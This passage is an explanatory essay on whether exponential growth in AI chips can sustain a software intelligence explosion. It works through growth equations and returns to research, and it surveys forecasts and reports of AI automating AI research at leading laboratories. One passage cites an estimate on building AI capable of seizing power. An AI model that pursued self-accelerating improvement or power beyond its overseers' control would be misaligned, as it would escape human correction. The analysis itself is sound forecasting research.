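# Can exponential growth in physical compute by itself sustain a software intelligence explosion?

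## Effective compute and the software feedback loop

AI systems have improved partly because developers have used more computing power, by buying more or better chips, and partly because they have improved nearly everything else, including training methods, data, network design, and the code and tools around a finished model. Researchers call this second part software. A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, each improvement produces more or better AI researchers, and progress keeps speeding up even though the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025) named the scenario in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The fixed stock is a modelling choice. Companies are in fact adding chips at a roughly exponential pace, and people disagree about how that affects the odds of an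 explosion.

### Compute, software efficiency and effective compute

Physical compute, K, is the stock of AI chips, measured in operations per second. Software efficiency, A, is how much useful AI work one unit of physical compute yields with current algorithms, data and tools. Effective compute is A × K.

Suppose a laboratory's chips perform 10^21 operations per second in total, and one AI researcher working at human pace needs 10^15. The laboratory can run a million of them. If its staff find a way to do the same work with half the operations, A doubles and the same chips can run two million. Buying a second, identical set of chips instead would also allow two million, and doing both would allow four million.

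Effective compute is the product of physical compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. In natural-log units, a growth rate g of 0.92 means multiplying by about 2.5 each year. Eth and Davidson estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year, or g = 1.39. If a laboratory's physical compute grew 2.5-fold and its software efficiency fourfold in a year, its effective compute would grow tenfold, which corresponds to g = 0.92 + 1.39 = 2.31.

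Eth and Davidson's six-month figure is a compromise between two estimates. The research group Epoch estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A more informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved roughly every 3.6 months, but that number also includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Neither estimate captures gains that let a model do something no earlier model could do at any price. Eth and Davidson count such a gain as a doubling of software if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This convention lets them use A in an equation, but A is still just as hard to measure. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues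 (2026), a group of academics and staff of several AI companies, acknowledge that nobody yet knows how A should weigh efficiency against new capabilities.

### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant proportional rate, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Growth is superexponential if the proportional rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which doubling times shrink so quickly that the quantity would reach infinity on a finite date if nothing stopped it.

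Four quantities that all take two months over their first doubling can end up in very different places:

| Growth | Successive doubling times (months) | Size after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing, or a "fizzle" | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | between 4 and 8 times the start |
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 16 times |
| Superexponential, not hyperbolic | 2, 1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.86 … | about 130 times |
| Hyperbolic | 2, 1.5, 1.125, 0.84 … | infinite |

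Eth and Davidson use the slowing, exponential and hyperbolic sequences in a toy model. In the hyperbolic sequence, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take exactly eight months in total. In the other superexponential sequence, the nth doubling takes 6/(n+2) months. These doublings also become arbitrarily short, but they shrink so slowly that their total time grows without limit.

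The model reaches infinity at a finite date, which is best read as a sign that it stops applying before then. No real quantity becomes infinite, and Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

An intelligence explosion requires the doubling time of growth to shrink. A quantity that doubles every week forever grows quickly, but its growth is only exponential because the doubling time stays constant. If the doubling time instead falls from ten years to nine, then to eight, growth is superexponential, even though it would look slow for decades.

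### How the loop runs

In the software feedback loop, AI systems do AI research that raises software efficiency. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which do the next round of research.

In Eth and Davidson's toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the easy ideas are gone and the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. The doubling after that needs eighteen papers, which takes four researchers four and a half months. Research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows down. If the second doubling needs only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling is quicker still. The threshold between these cases is when the number of papers needed exactly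 doubles each time, which gives steady exponential growth.

The software version of the loop attracts people who expect rapid change because of its short turnaround time and the possible size of its workforce. A laboratory can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. As for the workforce, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to a working day, so OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

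That estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's systems, but it might need far more. Eth and Davidson consider the case in which the first such systems must "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million of them do the work of a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would later reduce the compute needed, but the feedback loop would start with much less AI labor.

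### How much AI research AI already does

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects about sixty years of definitions, starting with Good's. The first definitions in the collection to specify a fixed stock of compute date from 2025.

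By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the work at the leading laboratories, mostly under human direction. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June it had used fewer agent-workdays than human ones. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

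AI models are weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of its models on 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate model, acting as judge, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. This sample favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

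None of these shares translates directly into faster progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to the code figure and estimated that a researcher's total output had more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as terse as the old. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at the evaluation nonprofit METR dispute it.

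The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were growing at 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between 12 and 1.9 gives some idea of how much of a self-reported productivity gain can fail to show up in the finished model. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

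METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute could still have been growing at its earlier rate. OpenAI reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026 and also notes that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025. The laboratories' figures therefore describe AI research on a growing stock of chips, and nobody has yet observed the feedback loop with a fixed stock.

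### The growth equation

How quickly software improves depends on how much research goes into it, and on how many of the easier improvements earlier research has already used up. A larger effort helps, though two teams working side by side may find the same thing. Economists who study innovation commonly write these ideas in one line:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which software efficiency A rises, R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, θ · R^λ / A^β, where the numerator reflects research effort and the denominator reflects the difficulty of finding new ideas.

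The exponent λ measures how much parallel effort is wasted, with lower values meaning more waste. At λ = 1 no work is duplicated, and doubling effort doubles progress. At λ = 0.5 doubling effort gives only 1.41 times the progress, so a laboratory must quadruple its effort to double its pace. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 they do not get harder, and a team of constant size produces the same percentage improvement every year. At β = 1 each doubling of A halves the percentage improvement that the same team can produce each year.

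The ratio r = λ/β, which analysts call the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 2, and each doubling of all the research ever done buys two doublings of software. (With λ below 1 the rule holds when effort grows at a steady rate.)

R does not have to be human. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes a feedback loop. The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and dies down if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months as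 it was at the start.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas duplicated effort would make output less than double. If r stays the same but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 44 months. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ and β also affect how soon the acceleration would be noticeable.

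The value of r is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, and their 90% intervals extend from below 0.4 to above 3. Chan and colleagues also leave compute and data bottlenecks out of the equation for simplicity, although AI research requires chips for testing ideas as well as for running the AI researchers.

All the calculations above hold K fixed, but K is growing. More chips can run more AI researchers, which raises R, and a higher R raises the growth rate of A. Eth and Davidson note early in their report that, since hardware probably won't stay constant once AI can automate AI research, "an intelligence explosion may be even more likely" than their analysis implies. They mean an intelligence explosion in general, because their definition of a software intelligence explosion keeps hardware constant. Chan and colleagues similarly claim that AI-driven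 improvements in hardware could make an explosion all the more likely, but their claim depends on AI itself improving the hardware. Growing compute alone makes an explosion more likely only if chips arriving at a steady exponential rate, for reasons unconnected with AI progress, can make software doublings keep getting shorter.

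## Why analysts freeze the compute stock

AI software could be improving quickly for either of two reasons. Its progress may be keeping pace with the researchers and chips that laboratories add each year. Or better software may itself be supplying the extra research effort, in which case progress could continue, and even speed up, with no new people or chips. These two cases can look alike for years. To tell them apart, analysts imagine freezing compute and every other input that software doesn't supply itself, then ask how software progress would change.

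### What growing inputs do on their own

Suppose research effort R grows at a constant rate n for reasons unconnected with software, such as steady hiring. The growth rate of software is

g_A = θ · R^λ / A^β

The numerator, effort, grows at the rate λn, and the denominator, difficulty, grows at the rate β · g_A. While software is growing slowly, effort outpaces difficulty and g_A rises. While software is growing quickly, difficulty outpaces effort and g_A falls. It settles where the two balance:

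β · g_A = λ · n, so g_A = λn/β = r · n

If a laboratory doubles its research effort every year, n is 0.69. With r = 0.5, software eventually grows at a rate of 0.35 a year, or about 1.4-fold annually. With r = 2, it eventually grows at 1.39 a year, or fourfold annually. Growth is steady and exponential in both cases, so an observer can't tell from that steadiness whether r is above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) use the same balance to estimate r, dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. This method works only if we know which inputs mattered and how fast each one grew.

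Two histories that Eth and Davidson mention show that steady exponential growth is weak evidence about r. Output per person grew at a roughly constant rate through the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially at a faster rate, which implies an r below 1 for technology as a whole. For computer hardware, Davidson earlier estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, which makes r about 7, though this may be too high. Hardware nevertheless improved at a fairly steady exponential pace for decades. An r of 7 did not cause an explosion because people did most of the research, and faster chips did not increase the number of researchers.

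A visible speed-up would not settle the question either. Suppose an AI tool permanently doubles every researcher's output, and effort keeps growing at the rate n from its new, higher level. Software growth immediately jumps by a factor of 2^λ, then gradually falls back to r · n because the extra effort uses up the easier ideas sooner.

### What happens when the chips stop growing

In a laboratory where a fixed staff of L people does all the research, g_A = θ · L^λ / A^β. For any β above zero, the denominator rises as A grows while the numerator stays constant, so the growth rate falls toward zero. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth under this equation.

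Now let AI do all the research. Choose units so that one unit of effective compute runs one researcher, which makes R = A × K, and hold K constant. Substituting gives

g_A = θ · (A · K)^λ / A^β = θ · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since θ and K are constants, only the last factor can change, and its exponent decides everything. If λ is smaller than β, the exponent is negative and growth slows as software improves. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and growth stays constant. If λ is larger, every improvement in software raises the growth rate. These cases correspond to r below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also crosses 1 exactly when λ equals β.)

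Ord traces the substitution to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec. Moravec applied it to AI systems speeding up chip improvement.

In the table, β = 1 and software initially grows at a rate of 1.1 a year, or about threefold. The table gives the growth rate at the end of each year after the freeze, then the level of software relative to the start.

| Years after the freeze | People only, fixed staff | AI, λ = 0.5 (r = 0.5) | AI, λ = 1 (r = 1) | AI, λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) |
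|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 (1×) | 1.10 (1×) | 1.10 (1×) | 1.10 (1×) |
| 1 | 0.52 (2.1×) | 0.71 (2.4×) | 1.10 (3×) | 1.41 (3.5×) |
| 2 | 0.34 (3.2×) | 0.52 (4.4×) | 1.10 (9×) | 1.96 (18×) |
| 3 | 0.26 (4.3×) | 0.42 (7×) | 1.10 (27×) | 3.24 (220×) |
| 4 | 0.20 (5.4×) | 0.34 (10×) | 1.10 (81×) | 9.17 (about 40,000×) |

With λ = 0.5, AI researchers achieve more than a fixed human staff would, but the feedback loop is too weak to keep growth going. With λ = 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after about four and a half years. After one year, the r = 0.5 and r = 1.2 columns are only a few months' progress apart and would be hard to tell apart using noisy benchmark scores.

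The results in the last column don't require λ to be above 1. For a given starting rate, the path depends only on λ minus β, so λ = 1 with β = 0.8 produces the same numbers. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the difference is only 0.1 and the solution takes about nine years to reach infinity.

Constant growth on frozen inputs requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a strange coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still hold growth near a constant rate by putting up barriers whenever progress seemed too fast and removing them whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

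Freezing the compute stock tests whether software progress accelerates, but progress can be fast even while it slows. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This counts as a fizzle because each doubling takes longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to today's yearly gains from software and hardware combined.

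### How the definitions differ

Analysts who use the freeze disagree about what else to hold still and about how much acceleration to ask for.

Eth and Davidson freeze only hardware. They assume that AI has already replaced every human researcher, so the number of people no longer matters.

Cunningham and colleagues want a definition that also works while people still do part of the research, so they have to hold human labour fixed as well. Otherwise a laboratory that doubled its staff every year could count as self-sustaining. They call AI progress a self-sustaining acceleration when AI systems are enough to make it accelerate without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. In a note published by METR, two of the group explain that they avoided "recursive self-improvement"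 as a technical term because people use it for anything from the slightest feedback to fully autonomous growth.

Their test checks only whether, at the current level of software, a higher level would mean faster growth. The result can change as research runs into bottlenecks, and Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for an acceleration that later stalls. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use by a factor of ten reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Cutting it to zero reduces the total to 50, so overall efficiency can at most double, however quickly AI improves its half.

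Tadepalli's definition excludes such spurts. He holds chips and human labour fixed and requires that

lim inf (as A → ∞) of d ln g_A / d ln A > 0

Each further 1% improvement in software must raise the growth rate by at least some minimum percentage, no matter how advanced software already is. A temporary rise in the growth rate doesn't meet this condition, nor does a rise towards a ceiling.

The condition matters in his model because some research tasks always remain for humans, even as AI takes over a growing share. If AI comes to need less compute to run but doesn't take over enough new tasks, research speeds up only until the remaining human tasks limit its pace. If AI takes over more tasks but needs just as much compute, the laboratory spreads the same chips over more work and gains no extra labour. An explosion requires both automation and compute efficiency to improve fast enough.

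In an online post, Greenblatt and Mallen describe a "software-only singularity" as faster-than-exponential growth driven only by AI adding to the labour in software research, with the compute input fixed. They do not say whether human labour stays fixed too. In the comments, Greenblatt gives about even odds that such a singularity is feasible, counting only a run that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above its trend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the same phrase for hyperbolic growth on a fixed compute stock, which is a stronger condition because hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in finite time.

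| Definition | What stays fixed | Who does the research | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson: software intelligence explosion | Chips | AI | Progress keeps speeding up |
| Cunningham and colleagues: self-sustaining acceleration | Chips, human labour and all other outside inputs | People and AI | The growth rate rises as software improves |
| Cunningham and colleagues: intelligence explosion | Not specified | Not specified | Capabilities reach infinity in finite time |
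| Tadepalli: software intelligence explosion | Chips and human labour | People and AI, with the human share shrinking | The growth rate keeps rising however far software gets |
| Greenblatt and Mallen: software-only singularity | Compute | AI adds to the research labour | Growth is faster than exponential |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: software-only singularity | Compute | AI | Growth is hyperbolic |

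In the standard growth equation, software accelerates if and only if it reaches infinity on a finite date, and both happen whenever r stays above 1. Tadepalli proves that the two are also equivalent in his model.

Ord shows that the equivalence depends on treating feedback as continuous. Real feedback comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can do research. Suppose software starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current level. If every round takes a month, the level goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but software is still finite after any number of months. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after exactly one month. Growth in rounds can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero length fast enough for infinitely many to fit. Ord thinks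 this highly unlikely.

An analyst who counted only growth to infinity as an explosion would therefore have to exclude the monthly sequence. Shrinking doubling times are the more useful test, and the term "self-sustaining acceleration" is meant to describe them.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its effect, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition is closer to what most people worry about, but software can meet it without a self-sustaining loop if automation gives research a large one-time speedup that lasts long enough.

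### A simulation on frozen chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how much software could improve with a constant compute stock. The simulation begins when an AI developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies the cognitive labour going into research by 900.

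Chips enter this model twice. They run the AI researchers, as in the derivation above, and they run the experiments that test new ideas. Research input is

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

where L is cognitive labour, C is compute for experiments and the constants that set the units are left out. L grows in proportion to software and C stays constant. With α at its median value of 0.5, ten times as many AI researchers produce only about 3.2 times the research input, because they share the same experiments. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last, and the threshold for acceleration becomes λα/β above 1. At the median values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this ratio is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. That is acceleration, but only slightly.

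Three other assumptions largely determine the results. The first is that full automation makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. Since Forethought assumes that software had been doubling every three months, the median first doubling takes about 11 days. The second is that the returns ratio starts between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives progress about a 60% chance of accelerating at first. The third is that software has a ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above its starting level. The returns ratio falls steadily with each doubling and hits zero at the ceiling, so a run that starts at 1.2 stops accelerating after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling.

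Davidson and Houlden drew values from these ranges many times and counted how often software alone produced various amounts of progress:

| Total AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress. They attribute half of that progress to compute, so software alone has to advance as much as it recently did in six years to count as three years of progress. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as recently and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm change.

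These percentages include cases without a self-sustaining acceleration. An eightfold speed-up that persisted for a year would deliver eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, and pass the three-year mark without any further acceleration. Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump. Ten years of progress in one year is better evidence of a strong feedback loop, because it usually requires both favourable returns and a distant ceiling.

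Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants. In one, laboratories must use some of their software gains to shorten training runs so that training keeps up with the pace of research, and the results barely change. In the other, the speed-up from AI builds gradually over five years as compute grows, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. This variant also starts with higher returns and a more distant ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden suspect caused the rise, so it is weak evidence about the effect of growing compute. They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

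### The freeze is not a forecast

None of these analysts predicts that compute will stop growing. Davidson and Houlden call constant compute "obviously a conservative assumption" and expect more chips to add to progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the same point about its own model. Greenblatt notes that a software-only singularity can be feasible while a developer is buying far more hardware. In this usage, feasibility is a property of the software loop, whether or not hardware is also growing.

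Eth and Davidson have a practical reason for asking what the loop could do alone. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often argue that factories cannot produce better chips quickly enough to drive one. If software can accelerate on existing chips, that objection fails. Many proposals for governing AI by tracking chips would also fail, because a developer could advance rapidly without acquiring new ones.

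Other reasons for the freeze are weaker. Tadepalli holds compute fixed because chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods that people worry about. That may well be true, but it only justifies treating compute as an outside input, which can still grow.

Ord treats constant compute as an approximation, on the assumption that chips grow much more slowly than self-improving software. Whether that holds depends on how the loop begins. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That is a continuous growth rate of 1.19, slightly faster than the 1.1 at which software starts in the worked example. Without an initial jump, compute would be growing at least as fast as software when the acceleration was supposed to take hold. With Davidson and Houlden's median jump, software would be growing at a rate of about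 22 a year, and compute could reasonably be treated as constant.

Greenblatt and Mallen doubt that holding compute fixed is always the most useful case to study. They instead ask whether a developer could build AI capable of seizing power before using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold beyond its existing trend. They put the chance that this is feasible at about 75%, provided that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. It could happen through a software-only singularity, but ordinary progress or a single burst of automation might also be enough, or the developer might buy a larger share of the chips that factories already make.

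The frozen case can fairly be called conservative about how far AI gets in a given year. Whether it is also conservative about self-sustaining acceleration depends on how exponential growth in K changes the equation.

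## What exponential compute growth adds

Steady exponential growth in the chip stock makes self-sustaining acceleration no more likely than a fixed stock does. However, the usual argument for this leaves out the main way chips affect software.

### Fixed compute as a conservative assumption

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind researchers assume fixed compute and call their model conservative only "with respect to this assumption". Holding compute fixed makes the model underestimate growth, but it also leaves out experiments, which makes it overestimate growth. The researchers don't estimate the size of either error.

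Davidson and Houlden's version of the claim is about the amount of progress, and Forethought's simulation can be crudely corrected for growth in compute. If compute supplies half of ordinary AI progress, as they assume, a year of ordinary chip growth adds about half a year of progress, so four simulated years of progress would become four and a half.

Ord regards his fixed-compute equation as a lower bound for a different reason. The variable A measures only efficiency, so the model leaves out research that makes AI systems more intelligent, and a laboratory would presumably pursue that research as well as efficiency.

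Eth and Davidson's remark about growing hardware is a stronger claim than any of these because it is about the odds of an explosion. Extra chips could bring a laboratory far more progress without changing those odds.

### Why a constant growth rate adds no acceleration

The case against Eth and Davidson's inference starts from the rule that growth rates add. Writing E for effective compute,

g_E = g_A + g_K

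An explosion requires g_E to keep rising, so the thing to look at is how each side changes over time:

dg_E/dt = dg_A/dt + dg_K/dt

Exponential growth in chips means g_K is constant, so the last term is zero. Any acceleration in effective compute has to come from software.

At the growth rates in the earlier example, 1.39 a year for software and 0.92 for chips, effective compute doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling time stays constant because the product of two exponentials is another exponential.

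If software progress is accelerating, steady chip growth makes the growth rate of effective compute rise by a smaller proportion than that of software. When g_A doubles from 1 to 2 a year and chips grow at a steady 0.92, the growth rate of effective compute rises from 1.92 to 2.92, or by about half.

On this argument, chips could contribute to an explosion only if their growth rate rose. That would require something like AI systems designing better chips and building more factories, which would be harder than meeting the condition for software and take much longer.

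### More chips, more experiments

More chips also help people find better software, because a laboratory can run more and larger experiments, and the benefits of some algorithms appear only at large scale. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues list limits on compute among the things that could slow software progress. A larger stock of chips would therefore seem to make a software intelligence explosion easier to start.

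Defenders of the arithmetic can answer that feedback of this kind is common and usually harmless. Better chips run better chip-design tools, as Chan and colleagues point out, and this loop has run for decades without an explosion. To cause an explosion, a feedback loop has to be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Defenders can also answer that if AI systems expand the chip supply themselves, the result is a different and slower kind of explosion.

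Both answers are sound, but neither resolves the objection. The equation g_E = g_A + g_K is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever caused A and K to grow. It shows that a constant g_K adds nothing directly to acceleration, but not whether growth in K is making g_A rise.

Suppose a laboratory's software growth rate, g_A, is proportional to its chip stock, so that doubling the chips doubles the percentage improvement each year. If chips grow 2.5-fold a year, g_A also grows 2.5-fold a year, and software growth is superexponential although chip growth is only exponential. The identity holds at every moment and dg_K/dt is always zero, so the acceleration appears in the software term even though the chips caused it.

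Real laboratories may not work this way, but the example shows that the argument needs a theory of how software progress depends on chips. The standard growth equation provides one.

### Putting growing chips into the equation

As in the fixed-compute derivation, let AI do all the research and measure effort by the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R = A × K. (Experiments are a further input, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models separately.) The growth rate of software is

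g_A = θ · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

This time K changes. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the proportional change in g_A, which is λ times the growth rate of chips plus (λ − β) times the growth rate of software. Multiplying through by g_A,

dg_A/dt = g_A · [λ · g_K − (β − λ) · g_A]

The term λ · g_K is the push from new chips. It is always positive, so the reply about experiments is right that more chips speed up the search for better software. The term (β − λ) · g_A is the drag from ideas getting harder to find, minus the help from better AI researchers. When r = λ/β is below 1, the drag is positive and grows as software progress speeds up. When r is above 1, the drag becomes a second push.

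Doubling the number of chips doubles research effort without using up any ideas, so software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2^λ. Doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort, but it uses up ideas, which makes further progress harder. The rate of software progress therefore changes by a factor of only 2^(λ−β), which is a slowdown when β > λ.

The table repeats the earlier worked example, with β = 1 and software initially growing at a rate of 1.1 a year. Each cell gives software's growth rate first with physical compute held constant, then with it growing 2.5-fold a year.

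| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 / 1.10 | 1.10 / 1.10 | 1.10 / 1.10 | 1.10 / 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 / 1.02 | 0.90 / 1.73 | 1.10 / 2.75 | 1.41 / 5.51 |
| 2 | 0.52 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 2.38 | 1.10 / 6.88 | 1.96 / infinite since 1.6 years |
| 3 | 0.42 / 0.96 | 0.66 / 2.91 | 1.10 / 17.2 | 3.24 / – |
| 4 | 0.34 / 0.94 | 0.59 / 3.26 | 1.10 / 43.0 | 9.17 / – |
| In the long run | 0 / 0.92 | 0 / 3.67 | 1.10 / rises without limit | infinite after 4.5 years / 1.6 years |

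### Weak feedback: r below 1

With r below 1, the push from chips and the drag from harder ideas eventually balance. Setting the bracket to zero gives the growth rate at which they do:

g_A = λ · g_K / (β − λ) = r · g_K / (1 − r)

If software starts out growing more slowly than this ceiling, its growth rate rises along an S-curve and levels off there. If it starts out growing faster, its growth rate falls toward the ceiling, as in the r = 0.5 column.

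Adding the growth rate of chips to that of software gives the long-run growth rate of effective compute, g_K / (1 − r). For example, suppose chips double once and r = 0.5. Research effort doubles, which in time yields half a doubling of software. That software supports more AI researchers, who find another quarter of a doubling, then an eighth, and so on. These software gains add up to one doubling, so effective compute doubles twice. In general, each doubling of chips leads to 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) doublings of effective compute.

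With physical compute growing 2.5-fold a year, effective compute therefore eventually grows by a factor of 2.5^(1/(1−r)) a year, which is about 6-fold at r = 0.5 and 98-fold at r = 0.8. Growth is exponential in both cases, and would stop if physical compute stopped growing. The post *the ai explosion might never happen* makes the same point that, when returns are weak, software progress depends on growth in physical compute and can keep speeding up only if physical compute grows increasingly quickly.

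Exponential growth can still be extremely fast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports an estimate of r for computer chess, the field with the best data, of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, software progress would slow down if physical compute stayed constant. If physical compute grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would eventually grow about 220-fold a year, and software alone almost 90-fold. Growth at that pace would reach Davidson and Houlden's software ceiling in about three to eight years.

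The long-run growth rate is also very sensitive to r. At 0.68, one standard error below the chess estimate, effective compute would grow 18-fold a year. At 0.98, one standard error above it, the formula gives a factor of about 10^20, which no laboratory would come close to sustaining. Faster chip growth would raise the rate too. Google DeepMind's researchers cite fourfold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. If the whole chip stock grew that quickly, the r = 0.8 figure would rise from 98-fold to 1,024-fold.

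Software's growth rate approaches its ceiling gradually, at a speed set by λ · g_K. The remaining gap eventually halves about every 18 months at λ = 0.5 and about every nine months at λ = 1. In the r = 0.8 column, the growth rate takes a little over a year to reach half its ceiling and is still about a tenth below it after four years.

This lag matters for correcting Davidson and Houlden's results. At r = 0.5, each doubling of chips eventually yields a doubling of software, but most of the software gain from a year of chip growth comes after that year. Counting the year of chip growth as a full extra year of AI progress, instead of half a year, would therefore overstate its effect.

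Suppose full automation first raises software's growth rate to about 22 a year, as in their median case, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. After a year on frozen chips, software has improved 144-fold. On growing chips it has improved about 224-fold, and there are 2.5 times as many chips, so effective compute is about 560 times its starting level. If each factor of ten counts as a year of progress, as they assume, growing chips raise the total from 2.2 years to 2.7. The gain is 0.6 years when calculated from the unrounded totals. Chips supply 0.4 of that directly, and their effect on software adds only about 0.2. The crude half-year correction is about right in this example, but it is not evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

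### The borderline: r exactly 1

At r = 1 the drag disappears, and the equation shortens to

dg_A/dt = λ · g_K · g_A

If the number of chips is fixed, g_K is zero and software keeps growing at its existing rate, but if chips grow exponentially, the software growth rate does too. With λ = 1 and chips growing 2.5-fold a year, software progress speeds up 2.5-fold every year as long as that growth continues. The sum 1 + r + r² + … no longer has a finite total, because each doubling of chips leads to a series of software doublings that doesn't die away.

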